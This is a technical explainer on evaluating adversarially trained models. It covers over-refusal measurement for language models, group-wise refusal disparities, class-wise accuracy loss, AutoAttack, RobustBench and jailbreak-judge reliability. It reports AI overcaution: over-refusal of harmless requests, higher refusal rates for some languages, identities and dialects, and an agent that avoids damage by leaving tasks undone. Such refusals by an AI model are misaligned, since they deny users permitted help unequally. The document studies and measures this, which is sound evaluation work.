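Small samples add to the uncertainty. An increase of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, so given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of that size would contain only two or three refusals.

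A developer needs to measure refusals on both real traffic and borderline prompts. Real traffic shows how often users run into refusals, but the average can be very low even if a filter blocks much of what chemists ask. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other filters did. A few hundred borderline prompts are enough to reveal such weaknesses, but they don't show how many users are affected.

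### The evidence on GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI hardened with attacks from GPT-Red, is a much larger case of adversarial training than any of the models in Hu's table. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that it designed special tasks to detect over-refusal and that normal capabilities remained unaffected. The GPT-Red paper also lists over-refusal among the things OpenAI set out to measure, but neither document gives a figure. The claim may well be true, especially since the training concentrated on prompt injection and rewarded defenders for finishing their tasks, but outsiders can't check it without refusal rates from before and after the training.

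OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the safeguards placed around the model to prevent cyberattacks can get in the way of harmless users. They block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as the safeguards on earlier models. People whose request is blocked can retry it on a less capable model. Because these safeguards are deliberately cautious, the blocked requests provide little evidence about the effect of GPT-Red's attacks on the model itself.

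The system card's tests of disallowed content can't detect over-refusal, because their main score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's rules, so every refusal counts as a success. Another test in the same document avoids this weakness by also measuring whether an agent completes its task, during which it could accidentally overwrite the user's data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, avoided the damage 83% of the time, but it did so while completing the task only 44% of the time. An agent that did nothing would always avoid the damage but would score zero on the combined measure.

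OpenAI also has a method that could measure over-refusal before release. It takes past conversations with an older model, has the new model write its own version of the last reply, and counts how many of the new replies break the rules. In a test on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. Counting refusals in the same replies, and having people judge which requests were harmless, would estimate over-refusal on real traffic.

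## Checking which classes and groups lose most

A model can lose little accuracy on average but a lot on some inputs. These inputs may belong to one class, such as cats, or to a group that shares something other than the correct label, such as text by people who write in the same dialect. They may also be individual examples, like the 5,217 training pictures that all 60 of Lee and Chung's networks got wrong. A developer has to check classes, groups and examples separately, because a model can be equally accurate on every class and still do badly on one group within each class.

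### Ten classes with equal training data

CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, so class size can't explain uneven results across classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with PGD attacks at 8/255. PGD fooled the ordinary network on every picture.

| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Points lost | Robust, adversarial training |
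|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 4.6 | 53.0% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 5.2 | 57.7% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 7.5 | 48.5% |
| Plane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 7.7 | 55.1% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 16.9 | 31.6% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
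| Average | 94.2% | 83.8% | 10.4 | 44.7% |

Six classes lost less than 8 points. Deer, birds, dogs and cats account for 69% of the total loss, and they also gained the least robustness. (Elsewhere in the paper, the clean accuracy for cats is 1 or 2 points higher, which doesn't change the pattern.)

The gap between classes would widen somewhat even if adversarial training multiplied every class's error rate by the same factor. Cars did slightly worse than cats in relative terms, with the error rate rising 3.4-fold for cars and 3.1-fold for cats. But cars went from about 2 errors per 100 pictures to about 6, while cats went from about 11 to about 35. For someone who needs the model to recognise cats, the loss in percentage points is more useful than the ratio.

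Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with a larger network, with ℓ2 attacks, and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On SVHN, the digits 3 and 8 were the hardest to classify before adversarial training and also lost the most clean accuracy.

In an independent study, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wrote their experimental plan before running it. They compared how far each class's accuracy lay above or below the average in different networks. On CIFAR-10, these patterns had a cosine similarity above 0.93 across architectures and above 0.97 across optimizers and learning-rate schedules. On ImageNet, an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had similar patterns, but the gaps were usually larger after adversarial training. The ranking of the classes therefore seems to come mainly from the data. Benz and colleagues suspect that a class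 is weak when it looks much like another class, as dogs look like cats.

In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) removed four easy classes (cars, frogs, ships and trucks) from CIFAR-10 and retrained. Accuracy on the worst class barely changed, going from 68.5% to 67.4% on clean pictures and from 18.8% to 19.5% under attack. This helps to rule out another explanation, that the easy classes use up capacity the hard ones need, because removing them should then have helped.

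### Why the boundary moves towards the harder class

Xu and colleagues explain the widening with two equally common classes that have different spreads. Suppose each input is a single number. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The most accurate classifier puts its boundary at −0.34, where the two bell curves cross, and assigns every input above it to the hard class.

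Now an attacker can move each input by up to 1. The worst attack shifts the mean of the easy class to −1 and that of the hard class to 1. There are now about two easy inputs for every hard one near the old boundary, so moving the boundary to the right corrects about two errors for each new one. The total number of errors keeps falling until the boundary reaches 0.24.

| Boundary | Easy class, clean error | Hard class, clean error | Easy class, error under attack | Hard class, error under attack |
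|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.24 (robust) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The move lowers the average error under attack by only 2.3 points, from 25.3% to 23.0%. The hard class was as robust as the easy one before the move, but afterwards it fails more than three times as often as the easy one. The average clean error rises by only 1.6 points, from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the gap between the two classes' clean errors grows from 7 points to almost 18.

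Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary moves this way for any number of equally informative features, as long as the budget is smaller than each feature's mean. In this simple model the easy class gains clean accuracy, but no CIFAR-10 class did. They therefore add fragile features that adversarial training discards. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the hard one loses more.

### Groups of different sizes

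A class can also suffer because it is rare. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, study two normally distributed classes with the same spread, one of which is $R$ times as common as the other. The best classifier has clean error rates of

$$\text{minority: }\Phi\Big(-m+\frac{\log R}{s}\Big)\qquad \text{majority: }\Phi\Big(-m-\frac{\log R}{s}\Big)$$

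where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The number $m$ measures how well the classifier's weights separate clean inputs, and $s$ measures how far apart the classes remain after the attack.

Adversarial training usually lowers $m$, because the weights change direction to avoid fragile features, and this raises the error rate of both classes. It also lowers $s$. When the inputs carry less information about the class, the classifier's best guess depends more on which class is common, so accuracy falls on the minority class and rises on the majority class.

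One of their examples has four sturdy features with means of ±1 and 48 fragile ones with means of ±0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.75 and $R$ is about 7.4.

| Classifier | $m$ | $s$ | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 8 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Robust | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.003% |
| Robust, with equally common classes | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

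The change of direction alone lowers accuracy on each class by about 2 points. The imbalance raises the minority's error rate to 50% and reduces the majority's to almost zero. Average clean accuracy is still 94%, because the minority makes up only 12% of the inputs.

For such classes, Hu, Wu and colleagues prove that the robust classifier has a larger clean accuracy gap than the ordinary one when $R$ is above 1. The extra gap grows with $R$ until the minority's error rate reaches 50%. The result depends on the bell-shaped distribution. If extreme values are common, as in the Cauchy distribution, the robust classifier can have a smaller gap than the ordinary one when the classes are far apart. With a very large $R$, both classifiers assign every example to the majority, so their gaps are equal.

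They also ran experiments with $R$ set to 1, 2, 5 and 10. Adversarial training widened the gap in the unbalanced settings on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the extra gap grew with $R$, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, where they used a very small network, the extra gap shrank to almost zero at $R = 5$ and $R = 10$ because the ordinary classifier already got almost no minority pictures right. A small change in the gap can therefore mean that a group's accuracy was already near zero, so a tester also needs each group's accuracy.

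### Backgrounds and other accidental cues

In Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. A classifier that relies on the background does well on these and badly on the rest. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained on ℓ2 attacks and ten on ℓ∞ attacks. They trained only a new final layer for each network on Waterbirds. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than the ordinary networks did.

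They found the same tendency on ImageNet-9, where the tester can replace an object's background with one from the same class or from a random class. Random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for one trained with a large ℓ2 budget. Lower accuracy in general doesn't explain this, because the robust networks lost about the same share of their accuracy as the ordinary ones when noise or blur affected the whole picture. The robust networks lost a larger share than the ordinary ones on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings.

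A linear classifier shows why the type of attack matters. Suppose one feature describes the bird and another the background, and both equal the label in a typical picture. With weights of 1 and 0, the classifier ignores the background, and an attack with budget ε lowers the margin by ε. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the margin on a typical picture is the same, but an ℓ2 attacker has to split the budget between the features and can lower the margin by only 0.71ε. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favors using the background, which leaves a bird on the wrong background with a margin of zero. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε at once and still lowers the margin by ε, so using the background doesn't help. Moayeri and colleagues found that it does help against ℓ∞ attacks if the background feature has a larger scale than the object feature.

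Adversarial training doesn't always increase reliance on accidental cues. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that training with ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce it when the cue is only moderately correlated with the label, or when the real feature is easier to learn than the cue. Their evidence comes from theory and two-dimensional synthetic data, so it is unclear how often real images meet these conditions.

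A class can also lose accuracy because of the backgrounds in its pictures. Sun and colleagues show a picture of a bird that a network trained with PGD got wrong, where the blue background resembles those in pictures of planes. Giving all birds more weight in training would also emphasise the ones the network already recognises, so adding more pictures of birds against the sky would target the failure better.

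### Groups of people

There is less evidence on demographic groups. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) measured differences in robustness between groups in two face-image datasets, UTKFace and Adience. A difference found in one model doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed to it.

An attacker can also try to widen the gap between groups. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) describes face classifiers that combine adversarial training with methods for treating younger and older people equally. As an attack on this equality grew stronger, a measure of the difference in error rates rose from 0.03–0.04 to 0.72–0.78. A test that attacks only accuracy could miss this weakness.

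Several studies from 2026 found that language models refuse some groups' requests more often than others'. None of them isolates the effect of adversarial training, so it is still unknown whether this training raises refusals for particular dialects, languages or identity terms.

- **Language:** In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts containing "Black person". Gemini refused none in either language.
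- **Stated identity:** *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that a user profile stating a Black identity raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 points compared with a White one. Writing in a dialect without stating an identity lowered it.
- **Harmless statements:** *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes Llama-3-8B refusing a prompt in which the writer called Judaism "my heritage and my identity".
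- **Dialect after fine-tuning:** In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B at first refused 11% of prompts in both African American English and standard English. After fine-tuning for fairness, it refused 5.5% and 2.9%.

An average can hide differences between groups, as with Llama-3.1, where refusals fell for both dialects while a gap opened between them. If most of the attacks in safety training are in English, a model may learn to react to particular English words. This could explain the Swahili result, and it would apply to adversarial training too. To test this, a developer could send the same harmless requests to a model before and after hardening, changing only the language, dialect or identity term.

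### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), starts from a robust network and measures each class's errors on held-out pictures. If a class's error rate exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points, training gives that class more weight. The added weight improves clean accuracy more than robustness. When the researchers gave more weight to robustness errors on deer, the network made fewer of those errors but misclassified more clean deer. FRL can therefore also train the weak class with a larger perturbation budget.

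Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), from Sun and colleagues, stops each attack when the network first gets the picture wrong, so pictures from classes that are easy to attack receive smaller changes. BAT also adds a term that discourages the network from sending most of its errors to a few classes.

CODAT, introduced by Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, uses the class weights that make the total loss largest, within a limit η on how unequal the weights can be. For $K$ classes with average losses $R_k$ under attack, the weights and the resulting training loss are

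$$p_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,\big(R_k-\bar R\big)\right),\qquad \text{loss}=\bar R+\sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Suppose nine classes have a loss of 1, one has a loss of 2, and η is 0.25. The mean loss is 1.1 and the variance is 0.09, so the hard class gets a weight of 25% and each of the others gets 8.3%. The weighted mean loss rises from 1.1 to 1.25.

Zhi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network and budget. WAT is an earlier method that concentrates on the worst class.

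| Training method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's loss | 83.8% | 65.4% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 68.3% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| FRL | 83.5% | 71.1% | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| BAT | 86.5% | 75.2% | 44.9% | 21.9% |
| WAT | 80.1% | 65.2% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 66.4% | 46.6% | 32.3% |

Compared with Mądry's loss, CODAT raises the worst class's robust accuracy by 13.5 points, but it lowers average clean accuracy by 3.2 points and average robust accuracy by 0.4. BAT raises the worst class's clean accuracy the most, by almost 10 points, and also raises average clean accuracy, but it lowers average robust accuracy by 2.1 points. FRL improves both clean and robust accuracy for the worst class and lowers each average by less than a point. TRADES, which wasn't designed for fairness, also improves both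 for the worst class.

The gains vary between studies. Xu and colleagues used FRL with larger budgets to raise the worst class's accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 30.5%, but when Sun and colleagues repeated this, accuracy rose only from 18.8% to 19.4%. BAT had 8.4 points more average robustness than Mądry's loss in its own paper, which used PGD-20, but less in the later comparison.

Reweighting individual examples doesn't reliably help weak classes. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GAIRAT, which gives more weight to pictures near the boundary, had a worst-class robust accuracy of 20.7%, compared with 18.8% for Mądry's loss. But its worst-class accuracy on clean pictures was 3.5 points lower.

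### How many examples a group needs

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen examples right, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The network trained by Xu and colleagues got 173 of 1,000 attacked cat pictures right. The standard error is 0.012, so the 95% interval is 17.3% ± 2.3 points, or about 15% to 20%. With only 100 pictures, it would be about 10% to 25%.

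The confidence interval is widest when accuracy is 50%. At that accuracy, a tester needs about 100 examples for a margin of error of 10 points, 400 for 5 points and 2,400 for 2 points. Comparing two groups takes more examples, about 1,600 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

Benchmarks often have few test pictures per class or group. The Adience split that Nanda and colleagues used has 3,445 test pictures. Dividing them by eight age groups and two genders leaves an average of 215 per combination, which gives a margin of error of almost 7 points. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class, so the worst-class robust accuracies that Zhi and colleagues report, 2% for CODAT and 1% for Mądry's loss, differ by one picture.

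Picking the lowest of many results also exaggerates the gap. If all 100 classes had a true accuracy of 50% and each was tested on 100 pictures, the lowest measured score would typically be around 37%. With ten classes and 1,000 pictures each, it would be around 48%. Chance therefore can't explain the result for cats on CIFAR-10, but it could account for much of a gap on CIFAR-100.

### A checking procedure

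1. Before training, list the classes and groups that matter, including combinations such as water birds on land. Collect at least 400 test examples of each, or about 1,600 if a 5-point difference between groups would change a decision.
2. Train an ordinary model on the same data. For every class and group, record clean accuracy before and after adversarial training, and robust accuracy under the same strong attack.
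3. Find the worst class and the worst group on validation data, then measure them on separate test data. Give the number of examples and the confidence interval with each figure.
4. Change accidental cues while keeping the correct answer the same. For pictures, swap the backgrounds. For a language model, vary the dialect, language and identity terms in harmless requests, and have fluent speakers check that the meaning hasn't changed.
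5. Train several models with different random starts and inspect the examples that all of them get wrong. If many share a feature that isn't on the list, add it as a new group and collect fresh examples to test it.
6. Match the remedy to the failure. For a class with low clean accuracy, try BAT or FRL. For a class with low robustness, try CODAT. For a group within a class, collect more examples of that group, since class weights can't single it out.
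7. Repeat every group test after applying a remedy, because the improvement may have come at another group's expense.

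## Reporting clean and robust results together

Most papers on adversarial training report the finished model's clean accuracy and robust accuracy. A reader can't decide from these two figures alone whether the robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy.

| What a report should give | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary model with the same architecture, data and computation | How much the training attack lowered accuracy |
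| Clean accuracy of both models | How the adversarially trained model will do when nobody attacks |
| Robust accuracy at several budgets | Whether a model trained at another budget would suit the application better |
| Results under attacks not used in training | Whether the model resists more than its own training attack |
| Several runs, including any that failed | Whether the result was luck |
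| The rule for choosing the checkpoint | Whether the test set helped to choose it |

### A baseline that differs only in the attack

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with several kinds of ordinary model, and the accuracy loss depended heavily on which kind was used for comparison. Robust CIFAR-10 models trained for the ℓ∞ threat model were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the two gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points.

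Baselines taken from other papers can also be wrong. Bunzel found an exact architecture match for only 90 models and used a related network for another 94. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below the related network. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the related network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so Bunzel probably used the CIFAR-10 figure by mistake, which would make the real loss much smaller. Developers can avoid such errors by training the baseline themselves.

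The baseline needs to be trained on the same data as the robust network, because extra data can hide the loss in accuracy. The RobustBench leaderboard lists one training method twice with a WideResNet-70-16, which has 91.10% clean accuracy when trained with extra data and 85.29% without it. The only ordinarily trained network on the list, a smaller WideResNet-28-10, has 94.78%. Compared with that network, adversarial training seems to lower accuracy by 9.5 points without the extra data and by 3.7 points with it.

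But the extra data would have helped the ordinary network too, as the unlabelled pictures did in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment. The 4.6-point loss they measured would have looked like 3.4 points if only the robust network had received the pictures.

RobustBench's column for extra data doesn't cover generated images. The top entry used 300 million of them and is still listed as using no extra data, so readers have to check the notes under each title.

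A report that compares an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one should state whether they received the same number of weight updates or the same total computation. Matching the number of updates isolates the effect of the attack. But each PGD update takes far more computation than an ordinary update, so with the same total computation the ordinary network could have trained for much longer.

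### How AutoAttack works

Robust accuracy also depends on the tester's skill, because a badly tuned attack makes a model look robust. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and its loss function.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set intervals, it checks whether fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or whether the best loss has stopped improving. If either is true, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

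The usual loss causes trouble when a network is very confident. Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The network gives it a probability of 87%, and the gradient shows the attack which way to go. If every score is 100 times as large, the network gives exactly the same answers, but the probability rounds to 100%, the gradient becomes zero and PGD can't move. Croce and Hein's loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

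$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The value is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 for both networks.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
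3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer.
4. Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes per picture and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed, so a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 models. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

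Shortcuts in evaluation make robust accuracy harder to compare with published scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack and used only 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set. Its scores were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's, and some neighbouring leaderboard entries differ by less than that. A robust accuracy near 70% also has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points with that many images.

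### What RobustBench standardised and where it stands

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the data sets, perturbation budgets and attack, and did their own testing of submitted models. They exclude models that AutoAttack can't test reliably, which are those that have zero gradients, answer at random, or solve an optimization problem for every input. The leaderboard also shows a warning when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. This is a sign of gradient masking, because Square Attack should rarely find much that the gradient attacks missed.

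AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy under any known attack. Three of the entries add a component to another model on the list:

| Added component | Original model | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on Bartoldson's best network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
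| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three components seem to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the models are less robust than the originals under attacks that take the component into account. Bunzel's comparison uses the AutoAttack column, so it still ranks a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

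Progress on the RobustBench leaderboard has slowed. In April 2026, Bartoldson's 2024 network was still first on CIFAR-10, and in July Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. RobustBench is therefore a good source of tested baselines but a poor guide to the latest methods.

Each ranking also uses a single perturbation budget, and Croce and colleagues warn that a high rank doesn't guarantee safety in real use. Clean and robust accuracy also don't show whether a model's confidence is reliable. Most of the robust ℓ∞ models in their collection were underconfident, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. Rescaling the confidence removed much of the difference, so a team that uses predicted probabilities should report the gap after rescaling.

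### A misleading number in TRADES

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random starts. These are two of the runs:

| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

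Someone who saw only the first two columns would choose the unstable network, which is half as robust as the other. Seven of ten runs with these settings were unstable. Square Attack exposed the problem because it fooled the unstable network far more often than PGD-10 did.

A network can keep the TRADES penalty low by making its predictions stable, or by making its loss so jagged that the attack's small steps fail to find a damaging change. Li and colleagues found jagged losses in the unstable runs, and periods when the network did better on attacked training pictures than on clean ones.

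Lowering the TRADES weight, a common way to regain clean accuracy, makes this failure more likely. The next figures are averages of three runs on CIFAR-100 with a falling learning rate:

| TRADES weight | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Lowering the weight from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by 7 points. It lowers robustness by 0.6 points when measured with PGD-10, but by almost 20 points when measured with AutoAttack. The problem was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at a weight of 1 and none at 3 or 6.

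Li and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. This rule is common, but it favours checkpoints where PGD most overestimates the network's robustness.

When some runs collapse, the number of collapsed runs, followed by the mean and spread of the rest, is more useful than an average over all runs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, two of the four runs without resets collapsed. If the other two reached about 50% under AutoAttack, the average over all four would be 29%, which is not close to the result of any single run.

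### Several budgets

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks at different budgets and tested each network at every budget. Their own method, TCN, trains a single network on a mixture of budgets. The network takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

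| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 90.9% | 79.1% | 63.1% | 31.5% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 86.4% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 37.5% |
| TCN | 94.6% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 24.5% |

The network trained at 4/255 does better than the one trained at 8/255 on clean pictures and at both smaller budgets, so it is the better choice if attackers can't realistically exceed 4/255. A reader who saw only the last column would choose training at 8/255.

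The choice of attack also matters. Hou and Liu's main results use PGD-20. Under that attack, at a budget of 8/255, TCN beats the network trained at 8/255 by 46.6% to 45.1%, but under AutoAttack it is 13 points worse.

### Calculating a break-even point

When one model is better on clean inputs and another is better under attack, a reader can calculate how common attacks must be for the two to do equally well. Hou and Liu trained versions of TCN that differ in how often training uses a clean picture. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

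| Share of clean pictures in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 33% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 43% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 50% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that someone attacks. The first two versions have the same overall accuracy when

$$94.19(1-p)+48.27p = 94.56(1-p)+46.63p$$

$$1.64p = 0.37(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{0.37}{2.01}\approx 0.18$$

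The first version is best if attackers alter more than about 18% of inputs, the second if they alter between about 11% and 18%, and the 50% version if they alter less than about 11%.

These thresholds are less precise than they look. The clean accuracies differ by only 37 test images, and the table gives no spread across runs. If the true difference were twice as large, the tie would move from 18% to 31%.

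The calculation also combines each network's best clean score with its best score under attack, though the two come from different settings. Hou and Liu set the extra input to zero for clean pictures and to 8/255 for attacked ones, but in real use nobody knows which pictures are attacks. In their ResNet-18 experiments, TCN scored 93.9% on clean pictures and 11.7% under attack with the input at zero. With the input at 8/255, it scored 87.4% and 45.2%.

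A fixed $p$ is a weak assumption even for an ordinary robust network. Attackers choose when to attack and will do so more often if attacks work, so $p$ depends on the model. They can also keep trying. Suppose someone wants to get any one of five forbidden pictures past a filter, and each picture gets through independently at the error rates above. At least one gets through 97.4% of the time with the first version and 97.8% with the second, so the first version's 1.64-point advantage shrinks to about 0.4 points.

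Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the attack rate at which the models tie falls from 18% to about 2%. A report should therefore give both accuracies at each budget so that readers can apply their own estimates of attack frequency and harm.

### Average and worst-case robustness

Some applications face random disturbances, such as sensor noise, but no attacker. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, built a benchmark called PRBench that measures both. For average robustness, it takes the pictures a model gets right and measures how often the answer stays right after random noise. These are two of its ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10:

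| Training | Clean accuracy | Answers unchanged, noise up to 0.03 | Answers unchanged, noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Noise of up to 0.03 is roughly within the usual attack budget of 8/255. The ordinary network withstands this noise almost every time but fails every attack, so a high average under noise is no evidence of robustness in the worst case.

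The noise scores leave out pictures the network gets wrong without noise, while AutoAttack accuracy counts all pictures. Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test pictures the network gets right both with and without noise. At 0.03, this share is 92.6% for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the PGD network, so the ordinary network is more useful despite its lower noise score. At 0.12, the PGD network leads by 79.5% to 44.6%. PRBench concludes that adversarial training improves average robustness "for free", but for a user who faces only slight noise, the lost clean accuracy outweighs the gain.

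### Combined scores and trade-off curves

PRBench also combines clean accuracy, both kinds of robustness, training time and the gap between training and test results into one score. It rescales each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds up the rescaled values. A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

Suppose model A has 95% clean and 40% robust accuracy, and model B has 85% and 52%. Each accuracy is rescaled so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the two results are added. If only A and B are compared, each scores 1. If a poor model with 50% clean and 45% robust accuracy is added, B's rescaled clean accuracy rises from 0 to 0.78, and B wins by 1.78 to 1. If the added model has 90% clean and 0% robust accuracy instead, A wins by 1.77 to 1, although the accuracies of A and B are the same in every case.

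A plain average over budgets avoids this problem, but using one means assuming that every budget occurs equally often. In Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 experiments, training on a uniform mixture of budgets gave a higher average accuracy than training at 8/255 (71.2% versus 69.8%), but its accuracy at 8/255 was almost 4 points lower.

A trade-off curve of clean against robust accuracy doesn't require this guess. In the TCN results, the version with 33% clean pictures is better on both measures than the one with 43%, so the 43% version drops off the curve, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Among the remaining versions, raising the share of clean pictures from 20% to 33% loses 4.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained, and raising it from 33% to 50% loses 8.3.

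Curves also make comparisons between methods fairer. Most methods have a setting that moves them along their own curve, so readers can compare their robustness at the same clean accuracy. The robustness at each point must be measured with a strong attack, or the curve will have the same problem as the TRADES results.

### Checking the judge of a language model

Researchers can check a classifier's answers against labels, but a language model's replies have to be judged for harm, and in most studies another program does this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with human votes on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful replies (its recall), and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

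With a known precision and recall, a reader can correct the reported rate:

$$\text{true success rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

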